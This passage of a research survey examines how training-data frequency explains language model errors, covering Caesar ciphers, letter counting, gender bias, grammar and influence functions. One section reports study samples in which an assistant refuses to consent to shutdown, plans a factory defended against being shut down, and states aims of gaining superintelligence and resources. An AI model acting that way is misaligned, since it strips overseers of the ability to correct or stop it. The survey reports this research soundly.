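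Errors were much larger on rare shifts. GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct sentence at the common shift of 13, and 68.4 away at the rarer shift of 10. Many of its answers at a shift of 10 were well-known sayings, and one was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model has learned almost nothing about how the input relates to the answer, the likelihood is nearly the same for every sentence, so its answer depends mostly on the prior, which is especially high for famous quotations.

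GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not signal these errors. The researchers collected 15 wrong answers from three kinds of task, including decoding a shift of 10, and asked the model how hard each question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. The model rated all 15 questions 1.

### Results that fit less well

GPT-4 did much better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at a shift of 13, where it should have done best if task frequency were all that mattered. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of forum posts and texts explaining ciphers than C4 does. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

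Some errors also contained words from the instructions. For a sentence beginning "This decision was influenced by the political climate", GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so its general probability cannot explain the error. A prior that takes the prompt into account could explain it, because "decryption" is more probable after a prompt about ciphers. But estimating output probability would then require knowing the prompt as well as the corpus.

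The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks. When encoding text with a shift of 13, GPT-4 scored 21 percent on probable sentences and 11 percent on improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on reversing lists, translating into Pig Latin or joining letters. In counting, the effects were mostly small, and two of the four significant ones were opposite to the expected direction. The large exception was recalling birthdays, where GPT-4 scored 99 percent for the people mentioned most in C4 and 23 percent for those mentioned least.

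The third prediction was that input probability would matter only sometimes, so these weak effects neither contradict it nor do much to confirm it. The researchers propose that rare inputs cause trouble only on tasks where a model relies on what it has memorized about each input. This explanation would be more convincing if there were an independent way to identify those tasks.

The 2024 version of the study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a significant effect in every case except Gemini 1.0 on the cipher, where it got nothing right, and Claude 3 on joining letters. All the models except Gemini 1.0 decoded the cipher noticeably better at a shift of 13 than at similar shifts, but Claude 3 could also decode some rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues conclude that Claude 3 may have learned a more general method.

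They also tried two weaker models, OLMo and Llama 2, which scored 0 percent on most tasks. Frequency effects of this kind can appear only when a model sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails. A frequency count might therefore predict one model's errors but not those of a much weaker or much stronger model trained on similar text.

### Letting the model write out its steps

Most of these tests asked for an answer straight away, but models do better on many problems when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used this method to study frequency and difficulty together. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings, one letter at a time, at all 25 shifts. The correct answers ranged from real words such as "shrines"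 to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

GPT-4's accuracy was zero at most shifts, but writing out the steps raised its average to 32 percent. When the researchers gave it the same problem with numbers in place of letters, it answered almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires.

Three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy with letters. The first was difficulty. A shift of 25 is the same as moving one place in the other direction, so a shift of k takes at least min(k, 26 − k) steps per letter. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. The second was task frequency. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps but is the most common. The third was output probability. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of the most probable words and 26 percent of the least probable. All three factors had a significant effect in the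 same regression.

Difficulty may also explain why GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13 in the earlier tests. Shifts of 1 and 3 are both common and short, and each property may make a shift easier. This would explain the order without assuming anything about GPT-4's corpus, although nobody has shown that the model works through a shift step by step when it answers immediately.

The written steps show where the prior affects the answer. GPT-4 may decode the letters S, T, A and Z but still give "STAY" as its final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters the model wrote with its final answers for 100 probable and 100 improbable words at each of two shifts. The table shows the number of words in each group.

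| Shift and type of word | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

For probable words at a shift of 13, 55 of GPT-4's 70 correct answers came after it had written at least one wrong letter. For improbable words at a shift of 4, it wrote all the letters correctly 21 times but still gave a wrong final answer in 14 of them. Its tendency toward probable words corrected mistakes in the first group and introduced them in the second. The model could also correct more of its mistakes at a shift of 13, perhaps because it had memorized how some words look in that cipher and did not depend entirely on the steps.

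Writing out the steps still improved accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy was about as low as with no steps.

A chain of thought weakened one of the original results. McCoy and colleagues had chosen cipher shifts of 13 and 2 as their common and rare tasks. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, the difference in decoding between these two was no longer significant, but the difference between 13 and 12 was. The 2024 version uses 12 as the rare shift throughout. This matches the tasks more fairly for difficulty, since shifts of 13 and 12 take almost the same number of steps, but the researchers did not first choose the comparison that best supports the prediction.

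### Models trained to reason

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on an early version, o1-preview. The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Accuracy also tended to be higher for more probable answers when the model reversed lists, swapped articles and translated from Pig Latin.

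Task frequency mattered much less for o1-preview than for GPT-4. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview had similar scores on both versions. It was right 100 percent of the time when joining first letters and 99.9 percent of the time when joining second letters, a task on which GPT-4 scored 3 percent. Joining second letters is unlikely to have become common online between the two models, so training in reasoning and the chance to reason before answering are more likely explanations for the improvement.

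Scores this close to 100 percent, however, left little room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the sorting task, they used only words beginning with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. In the cipher task, o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were probable, but better with 13 when they were less probable. So frequency still affected performance once the tasks were hard enough, at least in these two cases.

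OpenAI also reports how many tokens o1 uses for its hidden reasoning, which gives another measure of difficulty. The model tended to use more tokens for improbable answers in all four tasks. It also used far more for the rare cipher and for joining second letters than for the common versions of those tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The other three pairs of common and rare tasks showed almost no difference. A frequency effect can therefore appear in token use when it no longer appears in accuracy, but it does not always do so.

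The researchers propose two explanations for the remaining sensitivity to probability. The model may favor probable text as it writes its reasoning, as GPT-4 did when decoding ciphers step by step. Or, if it considers several lines of reasoning, it may favor those leading to a more probable answer. The researchers cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI shows users only the final answer and the number of tokens.

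No one appears to have repeated these tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still illustrates the effect with GPT-4's scores of 51 and 13 percent. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview and would probably get most of the original questions right, so a useful test would need harder ones. It is not known whether improbable answers still cause more errors in these models.

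In the closest recent work, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a prior directly by giving three small models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a model without a prior preference would give all 26 options, including a shift of zero, the same probability. None of the models did. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, strongly favored a few shifts, mostly low ones. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts.

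Cheng and colleagues suggest that the larger Gemma model's preference for a single shift might reflect Caesar's use of 3. But if the models' preferences followed the counts in C4, all three models should have favored 13. The models had to answer with a number, and small numbers are common in all kinds of text, so a preference for low shifts may have nothing to do with ciphers. The experiment did not measure whether the models decode messages more accurately at the shifts they favor.

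## Failures that counts did not predict

In some cases, researchers had a plausible corpus count, but the model's errors were unrelated to it or were the opposite of what it predicted. Defenders of frequency explanations usually reply that the researchers counted the wrong thing. This is sometimes true, but the explanation can't be tested if its defenders can always switch to another count.

### Counting letters in words

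Many models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". If models know common words better than rare ones, they should miscount letters mostly in rare words. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,000 words picked at random from a list of about 333,000. Eight models reported how often each letter appears in each word, and a word was marked wrong if any of its letter counts was wrong. GPT-4o, the best of them, failed on 17 percent of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half.

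The table shows how strongly five properties of a word correlated with errors. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the eight models.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

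Word frequency was almost useless as a predictor. The sample limits this result a little. Only about 3 percent of words picked this way are among the 10,000 most common, so the test mostly compared rare words with even rarer ones and could have missed an advantage for everyday words.

Every model except Mixtral-8x7B made more errors counting more common letters, the opposite of what letter frequency would predict. Fu and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because a common letter is more likely to appear twice in the same word, and error rates rose steeply once a letter appeared more than once. The models seldom reported letters that were not in the word, so they could mostly tell which letters it contained but were bad at counting them.

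Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter appears in a word, without letting them reason first. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Yet a simple classifier could read the right count from the models' internal states at the end of the word more than 80 percent of the time. The last layers then moved probability away from the right count, and the Qwen and Gemma base models usually answered "1".

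However, the classifier may have relied on easier clues such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more copies of any letter. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found that their classifiers did no better on counting tasks than predictions based on such clues, until the researchers chose words for which the clues were useless. Even then, classifiers using the internal states at the word predicted its number of distinct letters only 8 to 10 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common answer.

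Newer models do much better on related tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, mostly recent ones, on finding the length of a string rather than counting one letter. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 70, 88 and 96 percent. On a harder task, copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, the best of the eight models scored 6.75 percent. The benchmark left out the strongest closed models, which probably do better.

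Larni and colleagues also paired English words with random strings of the same length. If familiar text were easier to process, the models should have done better on English. Across all tasks, 172 of 197 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the models did better on random strings in 23 of the other 25. Larni's team attributes this to tokenization, because a token covers 3.2 characters of English on average but only 1.9 characters of a random string, so more of the spelling is hidden inside tokens in English. In Fu's experiment, though, models made about as many errors when two copies of a letter were in separate tokens as when they were in the same one. Tokenization may matter more for measuring a string than for counting one of its letters.

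### Gender preferences without gendered words

People often attribute a model's gender bias to word associations in its corpus. If "nurse" appears more often near "she" than near "he", the model may prefer "she" in sentences about nurses. If this explanation is right, the preference should disappear in sentences without gender-associated words.

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, tested this with counts from the Pile, on which several of their models trained. They gave each word w the score

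δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he), where PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) · p(g))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur close together than chance would predict. A score of zero means that the word w is equally associated with both pronouns. The researchers kept only sentences in which every word scored close to zero, such as "We appreciate that he's here", and compared each one with its "she" version. They called a model fair on a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

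The 28 models were fair on only 9 to 41 percent of these pairs. The standard is fairly strict, since a split of 63 to 37 fails it. But the researchers reasoned that most pairs should pass, and in a small check, six people on average judged 97 percent of the generated sentences neutral.

Tightening the limit on word scores changed fairness by at most 1.3 percentage points on the shortest sentences the team had generated. The tighter limit removed only 16 percent of those sentences, so fairness had little room to improve. Winogender, an older set of sentences about occupations, was a better test because the tighter limit removed more than half of its sentences. Fairness there rose in 19 of the 21 models for which the paper gives this comparison, by up to 12 points. Single-word associations therefore seem to explain some of the bias on Winogender, but far from all of it.

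The filter also does not account for how common each pronoun is overall. PMI divides by p(g), so every word could score zero in a corpus that contains far more "he" than "she". The filter would therefore not remove a general preference for "he", and on Winogender the larger models did favor "he" by a wide margin. On the short generated sentences, the direction varied by model. Pairs that leaned female outnumbered those that leaned male by 58 percentage points in MPT-30B, but pairs that leaned male were ahead by 52 points in Mixtral-8x7B.

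Counts of single words could also miss gender associations carried by phrases. "Home" and "run" might each appear equally often with "he" and "she", while "home run" appears mostly with "he". One test would be to score phrases the same way as words, remove sentences that contain gendered phrases, and see whether fairness improves. Belem and colleagues did not run this test, but they clustered the sentences to look for patterns and found nothing obvious.

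Phrase counts also failed to explain a difference between two models. The Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned from the same corpus, yet the first was fair on 12 percent of the short sentences and the second on 31 percent. Any count of words or phrases is identical for both models, so something other than the corpus must account for the difference, but nobody has shown what it is.

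### Grammar with rare words

If models judge grammar by familiarity, replacing common words with rare ones should make them worse at it. *FreqBLiMP* tests this with 67 kinds of sentence pairs, each pairing a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one. For each kind, the benchmark has 1,000 pairs with common words and another 1,000 with very rare ones. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest at most once in about 6 million.

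The rare words made sentences much less probable in every model tested. Yet the seven base models still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly as often as before. Their accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points on average, but the change differed greatly between constructions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the common to the rarest words, averaged over six models. The last column comes from a second test, which asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable.

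| What the model has to know | Change, by sentence probability | Change, by yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| Which verbs can form a passive | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| Which verbs can leave out their object | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| Whether "himself" or "herself" fits a noun's gender | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| Which verb form fits a subject when a relative clause intervenes | +9.1 | +5.0 |

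The constructions that suffered depend on information about particular words. To see that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, one must know that "flounce" does not normally take an object. By contrast, subject-verb agreement depends on visible endings, which work the same way for rare words. Agreement can even be easier with rare words, because common words can be misleading. For example, "bags" in "the man bags" looks like a noun but can also be a verb. Word frequency therefore predicts large losses mainly where the task resembles recalling a fact.

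Some of the models' loss of accuracy on rare words comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 sentence pairs. On constructions where the models had declined, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7 percent with common words to 87.7 percent with the rarest, and they were twice as likely to say they could not decide. When only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended were kept, the models' decline on these constructions shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

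Counts of word pairs do not explain the overall results any better. With common words, 18 percent of the pairs the researchers extracted, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English. With the rarest words the figure is 86 percent, but average accuracy fell only from 77.5 to 76.0. Both the pair counts and the word frequencies come from outside sources rather than the models' training data.

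### Competition between forms

A verb can be common and still sound wrong in a particular construction. English speakers say "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books". Linguists have two explanations, both based on frequency, for how people learn this without being told. According to entrenchment, hearing a verb often, in any construction, makes people unwilling to use it in new ones. According to statistical preemption, the unwillingness comes from often hearing a competing form with the same meaning, here "donated the books to the library".

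Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, compared the two explanations in 14 models. They measured entrenchment by a verb's total frequency and preemption by

(c + 1) / (c + u + 2),

where c counts the verb's uses in its usual form and u its uses in the alternative. Suppose two verbs occur 98 times each. One always takes its usual form and scores 0.99, while the other splits evenly and scores 0.50. Entrenchment treats them alike.

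For each verb, Guo and colleagues measured how much less probable the unusual form was than the usual one. This gap had a partial correlation of 0.72 with the preemption score when total frequency was held constant, and 0.24 with total frequency when the preemption score was held constant. They also compared verbs that have a clear competing form with equally common verbs that have none. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gap was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a competing form and 0.91 for those without, where each bit halves the probability.

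These correlations are not very surprising, because training teaches a model how often each form follows each verb, so its probabilities should track the relative frequency of the two forms. Guo's team therefore also compared the counts with people's judgments of the same kinds of sentence. Preemption had a partial correlation of 0.58 with those judgments, compared with 0.12 for total frequency.

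To test for a causal effect, Guo and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 further on text with altered frequencies. Tripling the frequency of the usual form of ten verbs widened the gap between it and the unusual form by 0.73 bits, and making the two forms equally common narrowed the gap by 0.43 bits. Tripling the frequency of the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. Guo and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign that established forms actively block alternatives, but they acknowledge that it could also arise because GPT-2's original corpus already favored the usual forms. The experiment does show that changing the relative frequency of two forms changes the model's preference between them.

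### Phrases that mark failed attempts

Developers often use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched such attempts for short phrases that tend to appear when the answer is wrong. OLMo2-1B's attempts at grade-school math problems succeeded only 5.6 percent of the time when they contained "let's recheck".

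The phrases that marked failure were common in the training data, though they should have been rare if unfamiliar text caused these failures. Wang and Chen searched the text that OLMo 2's developers used late in pretraining and found a median of about 57,000 matching documents for these phrases, compared with about 950 for phrases such as "pizza is cut into" from the most successful attempts.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because "Let's recheck" fits almost any problem, while few texts have a reason to mention cutting a pizza. A large difference was likely whatever the model had learned. Wang and Chen also stress that such phrases are signs that an attempt has reached a point from which it rarely recovers, not causes of the failure. They attribute the failures to the model having often seen the phrase without learning what to do after it.

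To test whether more text would help, they trained models on 35 million tokens of text surrounding the failure phrases and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The table shows how often attempts containing a phrase succeeded, with the number of such attempts in parentheses.

| Model and phrase | Without the extra text | With the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, "let's recheck" | 5.6% (591) | 6.3% (2,166) |
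| OLMo2-1B, "there's a mistake" | 6.2% (745) | 8.1% (839) |
| Qwen3-4B, "the inverse of A" | 0% (56) | 49.9% (2,219) |
| Qwen3-4B, "then, the derivative of" | 0% (44) | 62.1% (335) |

A shortage of relevant text could reasonably explain the failures with matrices and derivatives, since the model had many successes after training on more of it. It doesn't explain the failures with "let's recheck" well, because the model used that phrase almost four times as often after the extra training without becoming much more successful. However, the model may have used the phrases on different, easier problems after the extra training, which could account for part of the improvement in the last two rows.

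Overall accuracy rose only slightly. In the version of the experiment that was run three times, OLMo2-1B scored 38.2 percent with the targeted text, 36.2 percent with the same amount of text found through neutral phrases such as "step 1", and 37.4 percent with neither. Runs typically differed by about one point. The neutral text also raised the success rate of attempts containing failure phrases about as much as the targeted text did, so Wang and Chen do not attribute the whole gain to repairing those failures.

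### When another count is a fair reply

A defender of frequency explanations can still explain each of these results by frequency. On this view, models miscount letters because small counts are common answers. They prefer one pronoun because of the phrases it appears in, and they reject "donated the library the books" because of the competing form "donated the books to the library". They fail after "let's recheck" because few documents show a recheck that finds and fixes a mistake.

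Researchers can reasonably change what they count, as long as the explanation based on the new count could have turned out to be wrong. The first property of a corpus that somebody measures is often just the easiest to measure. For instance, the number of relevant documents could not explain the reversal curse, but counting each order of a fact separately did.

Statistical preemption is a fair change to the frequency explanation. Linguists had proposed it for human learners long before Guo and colleagues tested these models, so nobody invented it to rescue a failed prediction. It also gives different predictions from total frequency for specific verbs. Finding that equally common verbs behave alike whether or not they have a competitor would have counted against preemption.

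*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* based its predictions on the frequency of each meaning of a word, rather than of the word itself, and they held only in some tests. Earlier studies of written English had found that "may" expresses possibility 83 percent of the time, while "must" expresses obligation or a similar meaning 84 percent of the time, so the paper predicted that models would favor those meanings. On isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, GPT-2's internal states identified the common meaning of each word 99 percent of the time, and the rarer one 26 percent of the time for "may" and 8 percent for "must". But on sentences spoken to children, they identified the common meaning of "may" only 27 percent of the time, and models trained on much less text did not show the predicted pattern consistently.

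The reply about letter counting is harder to judge. Fu and colleagues suggest that models may default to 0 or 1 because most letters appear that often in a word, but they proposed this after seeing the errors. The idea is supported by two other findings. Most wrong answers were too low when a letter appeared two or three times, and models count more accurately to common numbers than to rare ones. However, the Llama base models that Datta and colleagues tested spread their answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3, although letters presumably appear just once in a word as often in Llama's training corpus.

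Models would also make more errors on repeated letters if counting were hard for them. To separate this explanation from the frequency of the numbers, researchers could ask models whether a letter appears more than once, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. If the errors on repeated letters disappeared, the frequency of the numbers would be the likely cause. If they remained, the cause would be difficulty detecting the repetition.

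A frequency explanation cannot be refuted if its defenders count opposite results as confirmation. For example, someone could argue that models should spell common words well because they have seen them often, or badly because common words are usually single tokens, which don't show the model the individual letters. Either argument could be right, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the result is not predicting anything from word frequency.

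Trying many counts causes a similar problem even when each one is precise. Suppose a researcher compares a set of errors with 20 independent counts, all unrelated to the errors. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one count looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The remedy is to test the count that fit best on new errors, and preferably on another model.

Someone defending the frequency explanation can also keep narrowing what is counted. If counts of phrases do not explain a model's gender preferences, counts of whole clauses might, or of clauses in a certain kind of document. Eventually only text nearly identical to the test sentence qualifies, and its count is almost always zero. If two sentences both have a count of zero, the count cannot explain why the model prefers "he" in one and "she" in the other.

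A fair version of the reply about "let's recheck" would define a successful recheck before looking at any model's results, for example as a passage that identifies an error and then reaches the right answer. Researchers could then train matched models on more or fewer such passages while keeping the number of times the phrase appears the same. If the models recovered from errors equally often, this explanation would have failed too. If the defender instead counted only the passages from which a model had evidently learned to recover, no experiment could count against the explanation.

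## Tracing behavior to particular training documents

A count weights all matching documents equally and excludes the rest. For example, the relevant document count for Dante's birthplace leaves out articles about other Florentine poets, although these might also make "Florence" a more probable answer. An influence function instead scores each training document by its effect on an output, so nobody has to decide in advance which words make a document relevant.

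### The influence formula

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on a document z, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Training looks for the θ that minimizes J(θ), the average loss over all N documents. Now suppose one document z gets a little extra weight ε. The best parameters, θ(ε), then minimize J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each parameter increases, and at a minimum it is zero:

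∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Let f(θ) be the output of interest, such as the log probability of a particular reply. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

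The last factor, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss on the document rises. Training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H⁻¹ shrinks this movement in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because a change there would make the model worse on a lot of other text. The first factor, ∇f, measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. A document therefore scores highly if training on it would move parameters that matter for the output and that can change without raising the average loss much. We estimate the effect of adding another copy of the document by multiplying the influence by 1/N, and the effect of removing it by multiplying by −1/N.

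The formula can be checked on a model with one parameter. Take the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and let the loss on a number x be ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 8, and its second derivative is 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on 20 is 8 − 20 = −12. If the output of interest is θ itself, ∇f is 1 and the influence of 20 is −1 · 1 · (−12) = 12. The formula predicts that removing 20 will change θ by −12/5, or −2.4, to 5.6. The true mean of the other four numbers is 5, a change of −3.

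The estimate has the right sign but is a fifth too small, because removing a number lowers the curvature, here from 1 to 4/5, and the formula uses the old value. For N numbers, the estimate is (N − 1)/N times the true change, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of parameters may fit the corpus equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is a related matrix that never has negative curvature and λI adds a small positive number in every direction. The formula now approximates what would happen if developers trained the finished model a little more on the document while keeping it close to its current parameters and predictions. That can differ from the result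 of training a new model without the document.

### How EK-FAC makes the calculation possible

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works roughly as follows:

1. Keep only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Treat each layer as independent of the others, so that the matrix splits into one block per layer.
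2. Replace each block with two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million between them.
3. Use the small matrices to find a set of directions, then measure how much the gradients actually vary along each one. This is the eigenvalue correction.
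4. Add λ to each of these measurements, and divide the output's gradient by the result in each direction. This step takes the place of multiplying by H⁻¹.
5. Multiply the outcome by each document's own gradient to get its score.

The last step takes the most compute, because computing a gradient for every document in the corpus would take about as much as pretraining. Grosse's team scored many outputs in the same pass and searched only part of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens in most experiments.

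EK-FAC leaves out the attention layers and any interaction between layers. It also assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its parameters, so it cannot capture learning that requires several parts of the network to change together. On an 810-million-parameter model, its scores agreed with the modified target about as well as those of a much slower standard method. The researchers did not test how well that target matches real retraining, which would have taken too much computation.

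### Influence in small and large models

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would raise the log probability of an output by 1, which multiplies the output's probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1 on any of the eight outputs that Grosse's team plotted, and influences above 0.1, which corresponds to a probability increase of about 10 percent, were rare. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences held 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. A small share of the text therefore has much more influence than the rest, but that share still contains so many documents that a typical output has no single source.

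The highest scores followed a power law, so very high scores are rare, but a larger search keeps finding higher ones. The team therefore probably missed some sequences more influential than those it reports.

Famous quotations do have recognizable sources. For continuations of the Gettysburg Address and Tolstoy's sentence about unhappy families, the 100 most influential training sequences all contained nearly the same passage. Yet the top sequence for Tolstoy scored only 0.009, compared with 0.452 for the much longer Gettysburg passage. Influence measures the effect of adding one more copy, and a model that has already memorized a sentence changes very little when it sees another. The model may therefore still have needed texts like this one to learn the sentence, despite the low score. Very common text can have a high count even when every copy has a low influence score.

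The kind of text that scored highly changed with the size of the model. One prompt told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused. In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or nothing to do with it. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, the top sequences included a science fiction scene with a ship's computer called Hal and a story about a man near death in a desert. Both are about wanting to go on living, but they share so few words with the prompt that counting matching words would not have found them.

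The scores were also sensitive to word order. Grosse's team wrote test sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured their influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name scored high, even when the wording varied. Sentences that mentioned the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no further difference, so the remaining influence came only from the name. Translation gave a similar result. For a prompt that asked for Mandarin, a text with English followed by Mandarin scored 0.116, the same text in the opposite order scored 0.030, and a text with only Mandarin scored 0.020. These results match the reversal curse, but influence scores describe only small changes around the finished model, so they cannot rule out that a full training run would teach a model to use some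 facts in the opposite order from the one it saw.

### Replies about shutdown and power

Grosse's team looked at two more replies in which an assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI. In one, it planned a paperclip business that would defend its factory against attempts to shut it down. In the other, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the largest model, the top sequences for both replies were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. For the refusal to shut down, they were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with some wish to survive. In the smallest model, the top sequences were again mostly unrelated to the replies, and one for the paperclip plan was little more than the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

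The researchers conclude that such replies come from imitating kinds of behavior described in the corpus, rather than from sophisticated planning. They found no near-identical sentences, so the imitation was not simple copying. They regard their findings as only weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan might depend on so many documents that none would stand out.

The conclusion about imitation is tentative because the scores came from four models that had only been pretrained, while the replies came from a post-trained assistant larger than any of them. At most, the scores explain why the assistant could give such a reply, not why it did.

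A document's subject matter is also weak evidence that it caused a behavior. Text about AI and survival might score highly for any detailed reply about being shut down, including one that consents. Comparing the scores for a refusal with those for a consenting reply to the same prompt would have helped to distinguish text that influenced the refusal from text that only shares its topic. Kowal and colleagues (2026), cited in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), found this weakness in standard influence scores, which pick out text on the general concepts in a prompt rather than text connected with the specific trait under study.

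### Facts and procedures

Influence scores can also help show what kind of frequency matters for reasoning. A model that solves a math problem might be recalling the answer from documents that contain it, or applying a method learned from documents about other problems. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They drew 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the models' shared pretraining data and used EK-FAC to rank them by influence for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

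The reasoning questions came from three tasks: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations. The smaller model was given arithmetic and slope questions, and the larger one slope questions and linear equations. Each model wrote out its steps and could solve at least 80 percent of such problems. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain and the year a particular library opened, and each model answered half of them correctly.

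The researchers first searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answers. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where separate documents contained the individual steps. The table gives the percentage of questions for which they found the answer.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

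The figure for facts is probably lower in the larger model because its questions were more obscure. A more serious concern is that the sample might not have contained the answers to the reasoning questions. It did contain many of them for arithmetic, where the team found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 questions in documents ranked below the top 500. For slopes and equations, the team found only three steps in the part of the sample it searched, so the missing answers to those questions prove little.

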